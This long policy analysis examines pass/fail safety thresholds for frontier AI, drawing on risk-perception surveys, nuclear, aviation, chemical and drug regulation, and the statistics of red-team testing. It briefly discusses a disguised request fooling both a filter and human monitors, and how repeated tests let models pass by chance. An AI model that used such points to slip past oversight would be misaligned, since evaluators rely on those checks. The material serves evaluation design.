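Research on public attitudes to risk began with the question of how safe a technology has to be. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies, including cars, handguns and nuclear power. Participants rated the risks and benefits of each, and said how much safer it needed to be, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable.

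Participants thought most of the risks were too high. The risks they perceived were largely unrelated to the benefits, but they would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. This fits Fischhoff's later argument that no single level of risk suits every technology. The sample was small and unrepresentative, so the study is useful for the pattern of answers, not for any particular number.

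The participants also rated the risks on nine characteristics, such as whether people took them voluntarily, understood them or dreaded them. Slovic and colleagues concluded from this line of research that the number of deaths was only part of what people meant by "risky". People also cared about whether a technology could cause a catastrophe or harm future generations. This helps explain why nuclear power can seem more dangerous than driving, which kills far more people.

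People make factual mistakes about risk. In one study, participants thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases, when diseases actually killed about 15 times as many. But Slovic and colleagues argued that the public's idea of risk was reasonable, and richer than that of most technical experts. A regulator could correct a mistaken belief about death rates, but that would not entitle it to dismiss someone's special fear of disasters.

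For AI, this research suggests that the public may reject a pass line based only on expected deaths. Frontier AI is new, hard to understand and possibly catastrophic, and people tend to want technologies with these traits to be safer. Better statistics might not settle the argument. In *Risk*, a 1989 guide to risk controversies, Fischhoff observed that few of them are only about the size of a risk, and that many are about who gets the benefits or who has political power. For example, showing that a system broke into four simulated networks instead of six will not change the mind of someone who objects to a few companies controlling AI.

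Self-driving cars are a closer comparison because they replace human decisions with a computer's. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people in China. Some participants judged self-driving cars and others judged ordinary ones, and each said whether they would accept different rates of traffic deaths. The researchers estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them equally. Half of the participants wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

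If people felt the same way about other AI, a standard that only required a system to be as safe as a human professional would disappoint them. But the survey asked about hypothetical cars, and in practice people might accept a useful product that was less safe than they had said they wanted. Regulators can also check whether a car is five times safer by counting road deaths per mile, but they have no similar figure for a general-purpose model.

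The wording of such surveys can also change the result. Slovic and colleagues review experiments in which people reversed their preferences when researchers described the same outcomes differently, for example as lives saved instead of lives lost. A regulator should therefore be wary of basing a pass threshold directly on one poll.

### How trust is lost

People could find a standard acceptable as written and still not trust the institutions that apply it. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic gave 103 college students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant near their home and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had much more effect than good news. For example, students said their trust would fall a lot if officials had lied, but rise only a little if the plant was managed carefully and without incident.

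The only good news that had a large effect on trust was that local citizens and environmentalists sat on a board with the legal power to close the nuclear plant if they thought it was unsafe. A pass/fail standard for AI can likewise give an independent body the power to stop a release. The finding suggests that an outside veto may do more for trust than a company's promise to test carefully. Still, one item in a survey of students about nuclear power is thin evidence, and the board used its own judgement rather than a fixed pass line.

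Because of this asymmetry, a standard's mistakes could also reduce trust more than its successes increase it. Suppose a regulator approves 50 AI systems, of which 49 cause no trouble and one helps criminals shut down a hospital. The public would probably hear little about the 49. People may then doubt every system that passed the same test, whereas a mistake by one reviewer might lead them to doubt mainly that reviewer. A regulator could limit the damage by saying in advance that it expects some unsafe systems to pass and by publishing its errors, though Slovic's results give little reason to expect that this openness would increase trust much.

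### What AI experts want from thresholds

The most direct evidence about AI standards comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a survey run with the OECD in the autumn of 2024. Of the 379 experts invited from government, business, universities and civil society, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives some of the average scores.

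| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| If a system crosses a red line, the company should pause development and deployment | 1.27 |
| Different types of harm should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| A panel of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
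| Capability thresholds should help to decide whether to deploy a system | 0.79 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule, such as no deployment | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were neutral on average about a strict pass/fail rule based on estimated risk. An average of zero can mean that most people had no opinion or that support and opposition balanced out. Schuett and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates. The experts agreed that this was a problem (1.23), and agreed more strongly that companies might play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

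The surveyed experts were much more willing to support a strict consequence for crossing a red line, which the survey defined as an ability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards a company adds. A rule that stops deployment until a system no longer has such an ability is effectively a pass/fail standard. This suggests that many experts object less to fixed verdicts than to basing them on numbers that nobody can estimate well. The result does not show which abilities they would consider red lines.

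The survey also suggests whom experts would trust to run a standard. They preferred accredited third parties to check whether a system had exceeded a threshold (1.28), ahead of state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79). Private-sector respondents were less keen on outside oversight. For example, they gave an average of 0.5 to the idea that companies should tell an independent public body when a system exceeds a capability threshold, while everyone else gave it 1.33.

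These scores are only suggestive. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and only about 117 answered the later questions. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's own network, and nearly a third of respondents who gave a location lived in the United States. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they were. The answers are also two years old, and several serious AI incidents since then may have changed people's minds.

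### Public opinion on AI safety rules

Polls of the American public show broad support for safety rules. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed over 3,000 adults. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. When asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts, a larger share than chose the government or AI companies.

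In another poll, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 American adults something closer to a pass/fail question in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI after a good enough test with people who would never accept it.

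People can support rules without trusting those who would write or follow them. The Pew Research Center reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Among AI experts, the figures were 53% and 55%. People might have more confidence in an independent body, which would fit the Gallup result, but they may be imagining ideal independent experts rather than a real agency with a budget and critics.

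None of these polls described an actual standard. Gallup did mention slower development as a downside, but respondents did not have to decide whether a useful medical model should stay off the market because it had broken into six simulated networks. People who support safety testing in general might disagree sharply about that decision. The polls also cover only one country.

### Trust in a system that has passed

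Someone can support a standard without trusting the systems that pass it. A passenger may want strict aircraft inspections because she is afraid of flying, and still be afraid after the plane passes. The thresholds survey and the polls measure what people want from rules, not whether a pass would change how they feel about a particular AI system or whether they would use it.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people about hypothetical uses of AI, with and without a label showing that auditors had approved the system. The label increased people's trust and their willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. This is evidence that approval can earn trust, but the participants were judging everyday uses of AI, not a frontier system that might help someone build a weapon, and the hypothetical auditors had no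 record of mistakes.

An experiment could randomly assign people to read that a frontier AI model had met a fixed, published safety standard, that reviewers had approved it after weighing the evidence, or that its developer had tested it privately. Researchers could measure participants' trust in the model before and after telling them that a similar model, cleared the same way, had caused serious harm. This would show whether people trusted a model more when it had met a fixed standard than when reviewers had approved it, and whether that trust fell more sharply after they learned of the harm.

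Even a clear rise in trust would not necessarily be good. If an AI system passed by mistake and a hospital relaxed its own security because of the certificate, the system could do more harm than it would have done uncertified. Researchers would therefore need to find out whether people trusted safe systems more than unsafe ones. A pass/fail label gives people little help in distinguishing them, because it looks the same on a system that barely passed as on one that passed easily.

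## The record of general standards in other industries

Regulators of nuclear reactors, aircraft, food chemicals and medicines have applied general standards for decades. Their experience shows how such standards work when a company has a finished product and a lot of money at stake. The four industries differ widely in how much they leave to judgement. A US ban on food additives that cause cancer comes closest to a pure pass/fail rule, while medicines regulators weigh each drug's benefits against its risks.

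### Nuclear power

US law has required nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" since 1954, but Congress did not define the phrase. For the first two decades, engineers chose a set of severe accidents and designed each plant to withstand them with a safety margin. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025, until 1975 there was no method for estimating a reactor's overall risk.

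*Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk* (Jackson and Kunreuther, 1981) describes how this approach could miss a serious danger. The NRC required an elaborate emergency cooling system. Once it was satisfied with the system's design, it excluded overheating of the reactor core from the accidents it used to evaluate plants. Manufacturers knew the remaining scenarios in advance, and an application passed if the simulated plant met the standard in each one.

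In March 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Whipple (1986), in *Fundamentals of Risk Assessment*, notes that the first full study of reactor risk, in 1975, had already found that small losses of coolant and human error contributed significantly to the danger. Federal research nevertheless prioritized large losses of coolant until after the accident.

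The accident prompted the NRC to say how safe a plant should be. Under its 1986 policy, still in force, nuclear power should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and should be no more dangerous to society than other practical ways of generating electricity. Numerical objectives support these goals by comparing a plant's risks with those people already face. The table lists the main US figures alongside the British ones.

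| What the figure limits | Figure | How regulators use it |
|---|---|---|
| US: prompt death in an accident, for an average person within 1 mile | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | Safety goal |
| US: death from cancer, for people within 10 miles | 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes | Safety goal |
| US: damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Benchmark for judging regulations |
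| US: large early release of radiation | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Guideline for changes to existing plants |
| UK: death of someone off the site in an accident | Upper level 1 in 10,000 a year, lower level 1 in a million | Targets for inspectors |
| UK: accident that kills 100 or more people | Upper level 1 in 100,000 a year, lower level 1 in 10 million | Targets for inspectors |

Industry guidance for new types of reactor expresses the first two goals as yearly chances of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer. These numbers imply that an American's yearly chance of dying was about 1 in 2,000 from accidents and 1 in 500 from cancer.

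Deaths from a nuclear reactor accident are hard to predict because they depend on the weather, the local population and the speed of evacuation. Engineers therefore usually calculate how often the reactor's core would be damaged. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens, and multiply by the chance that each safety system then fails. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year would average about one core damage accident a century.

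The NRC does not use these figures as pass lines. *Implementation of the Safety Goals* (Chilk, 1990), a memo by the NRC's secretary, explained that the Commission had wanted to define an acceptable level of risk and increase public confidence. But in the same memo, the Commission decided that estimates were too uncertain for the numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards, and it called adequate protection a "case by case finding" about a particular plant and site. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a later staff paper, also noted that the policy "was not a regulation". Operators show compliance mainly by meeting detailed rules on design, testing and maintenance. The NRC presumes that a plant that meets these rules is safe enough unless new information suggests otherwise.

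The Commission had good reason to be cautious. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, describes two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, then recalculated that it was only twice as likely. If Sequoyah's chance of core damage had been 1 in 50,000 a year, Watts Bar's would have gone from about 1 in 3,800 to 1 in 25,000, and the change in analysis would have moved the plant from failing the benchmark to passing it.

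The goals also leave out some important harms. The Commission excluded sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk. It set no limit on contaminated land either, although NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much this could matter to society. After Fukushima in 2011, an advisory committee supported exploring changes to how the agency considered economic damage, but the Commission chose only to update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Both gaps would be serious in an AI standard, because deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of frontier AI and a cyberattack could do enormous damage without killing anyone.

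Even an apparently simple numerical limit was hard to put into practice. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radiation should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large release." NRC staff worked on a definition for several years and concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve. The Commission allowed them to stop in 1993.

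British regulators openly combine numbers with judgement. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes an upper and a lower level for each type of risk in its *Safety Assessment Principles*. It expects a new plant's risks to be no higher than the upper level. Below the lower level, its inspectors need not press for further improvements, although the operator must still make any that are reasonably practicable. Most plants fall between the two, and their operators must show in a safety case that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of AI with four older industries, notes that ONR must therefore judge each plant individually. This flexibility can lead to excessive spending. A 2025 review for the British government, led by the economist John Fingleton, argued that nuclear regulation had encouraged expensive measures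 for very small gains in safety.

The NRC recently considered a purely pass/fail rule for radiation doses. An executive order in May 2025 directed it to consider fixed limits and to reconsider the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which closely resembles the British approach. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency rejected a "go/no-go" system based only on fixed limits, because the evidence did not support a dose below which radiation was categorically safe. It kept its existing dose limits but proposed to drop the "reasonably achievable" principle, which ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) describes as a foundation of radiation safety for 50 years. The proposal would replace the principle with a "graded approach to dose management", so doses below the limits would still require some judgement.

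### Aircraft

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The regulation itself requires only that such failures be "extremely improbable". Less serious failures have looser limits of about one in 10 million flight hours for a "hazardous" failure and one in 100,000 for a "major" one.

According to European guidance on the equivalent rule, the number came from past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them. The limit of one in a billion flight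 hours therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a manufacturer cannot demonstrate this rate by flying a prototype. Instead, its engineers list the ways each system could fail, classify each failure by severity, and calculate its probability from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a catastrophe requires two parts to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance is one in 10 billion per hour, a tenth of the limit. But if 1% of the failures have a cause that disables both parts, such as a fire near shared wiring, the chance is at least one in 10 million, or 100 times the limit.

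Engineers must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is calculated to be. There is no accepted way to calculate how likely software is to contain a design error, so developers must follow a process of specification, review and testing that is more demanding when the consequences of an error would be worse. Aviation regulators do not rely on a numerical failure rate for software, although aviation is often cited as a model for setting numerical limits on AI.

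The Boeing 737 MAX passed this process in 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing too steeply upwards. The version that airlines flew relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way in March 2019, killing another 157.

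Boeing's safety analysis had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic", so the strictest limit did not apply and the design could depend on a single sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the classification assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. During development, Boeing also roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail but kept the classification.

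The value of a pass line therefore depends on correctly judging which line applies. A part that fails once in 100,000 flight hours meets the limit for a major failure. In a fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, it would fail about 12 times a year. That might be tolerable if pilots could always cope, but not if some of the failures caused crashes.

Weak oversight made the mistake harder to catch. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and an international panel of regulators concluded that FAA staff had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA.

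After the first crash, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency warned pilots but still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a solution, and the second crash came three months after that estimate. Both crashes happened in an industry with a precise safety limit, long experience and a specialised regulator, though the same system has helped to make airline travel extremely safe.

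### Chemicals

The Delaney clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, barred any food additive found "to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", or found to do so in other appropriate tests. It set no numerical threshold. Before selling a new additive, a company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the additive was safe, usually including animal studies. Scientists still had to judge whether a study was appropriate and whether it showed that the chemical caused cancer. If they decided that it did, the law barred the additive regardless of the size of the risk or any benefit.

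The clause was simple and left industry little room to bargain, but it became harder to defend as chemists learned to detect smaller traces and toxicologists tested more substances. In 1977, after a study in rats, the FDA proposed to ban the artificial sweetener saccharin. Many people with diabetes relied on it, and Congress suspended the ban before it took effect. Scientists later concluded that saccharin caused tumours in rats by a mechanism that did not apply to humans.

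The FDA tried to create an exception for trivial risks. It estimated that the lifetime risk of cancer from two dyes used in cosmetics was at most one in 19 billion for one and one in 9 million for the other. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that a similar clause on colourings allowed no exception, even for risks this small.

The ban could also make food less safe. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, pointed out in the same year that the clause could block a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while a more dangerous old one stayed on the market. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996 and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". *Regulation of Radiological and Chemical Carcinogens* (Overy and Richardson, 1995) had already described a wider shift in US environmental policy, from the strict Delaney clause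 towards allowing small risks that regulators called safe or acceptable.

The rest of the clause still applies. In January 2025, the FDA withdrew its approval of the food colouring Red No. 3 because high doses had caused cancer in male rats, even though the agency said the mechanism did not occur in humans. Supporters of strict rules might reply that Americans lose little when manufacturers have to use another red dye. The clause caused much more trouble when it threatened saccharin, which many people thought had no good substitute.

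The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety", without defining safety. For vinyl chloride, which is used to make plastic and can cause liver cancer, the agency based its standard on what the best available technology could achieve. In 1987 an appeals court ruled that the EPA first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, without considering cost or feasibility. It could consider those only afterwards, when choosing the margin of safety. The court added that "safe" did not mean free of risk, since people do not usually call driving a car unsafe.

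The ruling led to the survey that Fischhoff discussed, which found no level acceptable in all cases. In 1989 the EPA settled on a flexible rule for benzene, another carcinogen. The agency would ordinarily accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and would try to keep as many people as possible below 1 in a million. It could depart from the 1 in 10,000 figure after considering how many people were exposed, how uncertain the estimates were, and other health information.

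This process was so slow that by 1990 the EPA had set standards for only seven hazardous air pollutants in two decades. Congress then told the agency to start by requiring the emission controls that the cleanest plants already used, for a list of 189 pollutants, and to examine the remaining risk several years later. An AI regulator could similarly require all developers to adopt the best safeguards already in use while it worked out how much risk was acceptable. But this would permit too much risk in the meantime if even the best safeguards were inadequate, as they might be for a new kind of danger.

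The same number may also mean different things in different standards. The EPA's chemical estimates are usually plausible upper limits based on animal tests, whereas its radiation estimates are best estimates from studies of people. Overy and Richardson explain that the same calculated risk therefore usually represents much better protection against a chemical than against radiation. Baram's *Use of Comparative Risk Methods in Regulatory and Common Law* found that separate agencies could set different limits for the same toxic chemical, depending on whether they protected workers, consumers or local residents. An AI standard that set the same yearly limit for cyberattacks and biological weapons could give very unequal protection if analysts used cautious assumptions for one and typical assumptions for the other.

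### Medicines

US law sets a general test for medicines but leaves the FDA to apply it to each drug. A company must show that its drug is safe for the use described on the label and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. As Baram notes, the statute requires the FDA to review every new drug.

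Companies usually show that a drug works by comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment in clinical trials. These trials have something like a pass line. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if a useless drug would appear to work at least as well no more than one time in 40. The FDA has traditionally asked for two trials that meet this standard, and a useless drug would pass both only once in 1,600 attempts (40 × 40).

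The FDA has no equivalent line for safety. Its reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how much the drug helps, and whether doctors can manage its side effects. A risk of liver failure might be acceptable in a drug for advanced cancer but not in one for hay fever. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, under a programme that restricted who could prescribe it and required pregnancy tests. A fixed rule against drugs that cause birth defects would have kept it from those patients.

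This approach has also led to serious mistakes. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Trials before approval had not settled whether the drug carried this risk, and millions of people took it before the evidence became clear.

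In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because it removed a protein from the brain. The approval procedure let the agency rely on that change instead of proof that patients would benefit. Of the FDA's 11 outside advisers, ten had voted that the evidence did not show the drug was effective, and one was uncertain. A congressional investigation criticised the agency's unusually close work with the manufacturer, Biogen, which abandoned the drug in 2024. The case supports the worry that case-by-case reviewers give way to pressure, but it also shows that a fixed standard offers limited protection if officials can change what counts as passing.

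In medicines regulation, an approval covers a stated use, and the regulator can withdraw it when new evidence appears. Both features would be useful for AI however regulators made decisions. Withdrawal would work for hosted models but not for open-weight ones.

### Conditions that made fixed lines workable

Fixed pass/fail standards have worked best where engineers or scientists knew how a product could fail, had data on past failures, and could assume people would use it in a certain way. These standards also worked better when designs changed slowly and a capable regulator could check the manufacturer's claims. The table compares the four industries with frontier AI.

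| Condition | Aircraft systems | Nuclear reactors | Food additives | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known way of failing | Yes for hardware, less so for software | Mostly | One named harm, cancer | Partly | For some harms |
| Data on failures | Plentiful | Plentiful for parts, scarce for accidents | Mainly from animals | From trials and later use | Scarce for catastrophes |
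| Defined use | Flight within set limits | Generating power | Ingredient in food | Disease and dose on the label | Very broad |
| Slow-changing design | Yes | Yes, until recently | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regulator able to check | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

Whipple explains why the first two conditions matter. Engineering codes worked well for many ordinary structures and machines because trial and error had exposed the weak points in their designs. Reactors and airliners need "trial without error", because society won't accept learning through a series of disasters. Engineers therefore model the whole system and estimate its risk from the behaviour of its parts.

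Frontier AI also needs trial without error, but nobody can yet predict an AI system's behaviour from its parts in this way. An engineer can test a valve thousands of times and use the result in a model of the reactor. A neural network contains billions of numerical settings, with no table of failure rates. Safeguards are easier to test separately. A developer could measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request and how often human monitors miss one, then combine the two rates to estimate how often both would fail. As with the aircraft parts, that estimate would be badly wrong if the same disguised request fooled both.

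Some of the failures that a frontier AI standard would test for are already known. Testers can describe what counts as a system breaking into a company's network, and investigators have long experience with such attacks. They know much less about how a system might escape human control or combine several modest abilities in a dangerous way. The failures at Three Mile Island and on the 737 MAX suggest that even experienced engineers overlook important ways a system can fail, so people drafting an AI standard should expect their list of possible failures to be incomplete.

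Regulators could partly create a defined use. A developer might apply to release a model only for customer service, without access to tools that run programs, and need a second approval for anything else. The model would then be more like a medicine labeled for specific uses. This restriction would also remove much of the commercial value of a general-purpose system, and it would work only if the developer could stop customers from using the model in other ways.

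Rapid change is harder to fix. Aircraft manufacturers often sell versions of the same design for decades, and the 737 first flew in 1967. Even so, the safety analysis failed for a change to the 737 that had seemed modest. The NRC now has to regulate a wider range of reactor designs, and it is responding with less uniform requirements. Under an optional set of rules that the Commission affirmed in March 2026, developers of advanced reactors propose their own risk measures and performance objectives (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a further 553-page proposal to change reactor licensing. If regulators find a single set of detailed rules too rigid for several new types of reactor, they will probably have more difficulty applying one to AI systems that change every few months.

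The last condition depends most on political choice. Governments could pay for testing laboratories, hire specialists and give them legal access to models before release. For now, developers do much of the testing themselves, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, although the FAA at least had the legal power to refuse certification.

Frontier AI therefore partly meets the first of the five conditions, mainly for cyberattacks, and fully meets none of them. This is a strong argument against a single pass/fail standard for all the dangers of frontier AI, but a much weaker one against a standard for one well-understood harm, because the conditions would then have to hold only for that harm.

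Meeting these conditions is also not enough to justify a fixed limit. Medicines satisfy most of them at least as well as reactors do, yet regulators judge risks one drug at a time because benefits vary so much between drugs. One airliner offers passengers roughly the same benefit as another, so regulators can hold all airliners to the same level of risk. Frontier AI systems are more like airliners in this respect, since leading systems can do many of the same things and a customer who could not use one could often use another. If one system did offer something irreplaceable, such as a treatment for a common disease, refusing it for failing to meet a general limit would be harder to defend.

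### Goals and pass lines

Behrens and Özcan argue that AI regulators can learn from older industries instead of waiting for a disaster. Many of those industries adopted limits late. The United States, for example, first introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed. In the industries they studied, government agencies commonly decide what level of risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products meet it.

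The history of these limits supports part of the argument, because regulators set them before they could measure risk precisely. A British nuclear official, F. R. Farmer, proposed a numerical limit on reactor accidents in 1967, eight years before the first full study of reactor risk. Aviation's limit rests on a guess that an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures. An NRC advisory committee acknowledged in 1979 that engineering judgement would often be the main basis for decisions, but thought numerical goals would be a useful yardstick for that judgement. Uncertainty about AI is therefore not enough reason to refuse to set any limit.

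But some of the most quoted limits are not pass/fail thresholds. Behrens and Özcan write that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, but the Commission's documents describe that figure as a benchmark that should not be imposed as a requirement. The lower British level marks where inspectors can stop pressing for improvements. Even the EPA's figure of 1 in 10,000 is a presumption that other evidence can outweigh. Aviation has the clearest case of a number that decides whether a design passes, but that number appears in guidance on interpreting the regulation and applies alongside the ban on single failures.

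In practice, a safety goal that engineers design for and regulators consult can have much of the effect of a pass/fail limit, without forcing anyone to reject a plant because of one doubtful calculation. If an American plant's estimated core damage frequency is above the benchmark, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects any risk-based change the operator proposes to lower that frequency or leave it the same. In 2020 the Commission also described its safety goal policy as providing "an acceptable minimum safety standard for new reactors". The goals can have this effect because the NRC can refuse a licence on other grounds, and without a regulator they would be only a statement of intent.

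The same advisory committee proposed in 1987 that the NRC judge its regulations by whether plants as a class met the safety goals, and not use the goals to make decisions about individual plants. AI regulators could use a goal in the same way. The goal could be a tolerable yearly chance of a very costly cyberattack. Analysts would use it to judge whether the limit on simulated break-ins was strict enough, not whether a particular system should pass.

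Analysts would need records of real attacks and near misses to do this. Whipple observed that the nuclear industry began systematically collecting data on failures of specific systems only after engineers started producing risk assessments that could use it. An AI regulator could begin sooner by requiring developers to report every serious safeguard failure, including those that caused no harm.

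## Whether tests of AI models can support a pass line

A pass/fail standard depends on a test that separates acceptable systems from dangerous ones. Testers see only a sample of what a model does, so even a well-designed test will sometimes give the wrong result by chance.

### Chance errors near the pass line

Suppose a standard requires at least 90% of a model's answers to be acceptable, like the pass marks in China's rules for generative AI. A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time should fail. But if testers ask it only 100 questions, it will pass about a third of the time. With 1,000 questions, its chance of passing falls to about 3%. A longer test also makes a model that should pass less likely to fail. A model with a true rate of 92% fails 18% of the time on 100 questions, but only 1% of the time on 1,000.

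The invented cyberattack standard allows retakes after 60 days, which would let the 88% model through far more often. If it took five 100-question tests, with new questions each time, its chance of passing at least once would be about 87%. A company could in effect get five tries without any dishonesty by testing five almost identical versions of a model and submitting the one with the best score. The regulator could instead add up the results of all five tests. The model would then need 450 acceptable answers out of 500, and its chance of doing so would be about 9%.

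These figures assume that each question provides new, independent information. But a model may answer the same question differently each time, because its choice of words is partly random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this by giving Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, each prompt 20 times with different random settings. A test that asked each question once would have matched the model's usual behaviour for only 92.5% of prompts. Asking three times raised this to 95%.

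Repeating the same questions is no substitute for asking new ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Running those tasks again would reveal almost nothing about how it would do on different ones. If a developer reports 6,000 trials that consist of 60 tasks repeated 100 times, it may therefore have much less evidence than it would from 6,000 different tasks.

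To guard against lucky passes, a regulator could require 90% confidence that a system's true failure rate is below the limit. A system exactly at the limit would then pass no more than 10% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, calculates how many trials this takes when the limit is 5%. An agent that never fails during testing needs about 45 trials. By the same method, an agent that fails once needs 77. The number grows very quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit, reaching almost 900 for an agent that fails 4% of the time and about 3,300 for one that fails 4.5% of the time.

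To save money, *CORE-RL* suggests adding trials only if the early results leave a realistic chance of certification. This is sensible, but the regulator must use a statistical method designed for deciding when to stop as results come in. A developer who checks an ordinary confidence bound after every trial, and stops as soon as it meets the pass line, has again had many chances to pass by luck. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses bounds that remain valid whenever testing stops, though they are somewhat wider than ordinary ones and so require more trials.

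### Proving that failures are rare

A limit of 5% might do for clumsy answers, but for help with a biological weapon a regulator would want a far lower one. The best possible test result is then no failures at all, and statisticians have a simple rule for interpreting it. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is approximately

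3 / n.

If a model completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This is known as the rule of three. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure show that the rate is probably below 0.1%. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion, and testers would need about three billion trials without a failure to show that a model meets it. At one trial per second, that would take 95 years, although computers could run many trials at once.

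*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests in which evaluators send a model harmful requests and count how often it complies. StrongREJECT and AdvBench are public collections of such requests. The table shows what testers can conclude if a model refuses every request, and how often a model that complies with one harmful request in 1,000 would still do so.

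| Number of requests | Upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence | Chance of a perfect result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 0.95% | 73% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% | 59% |
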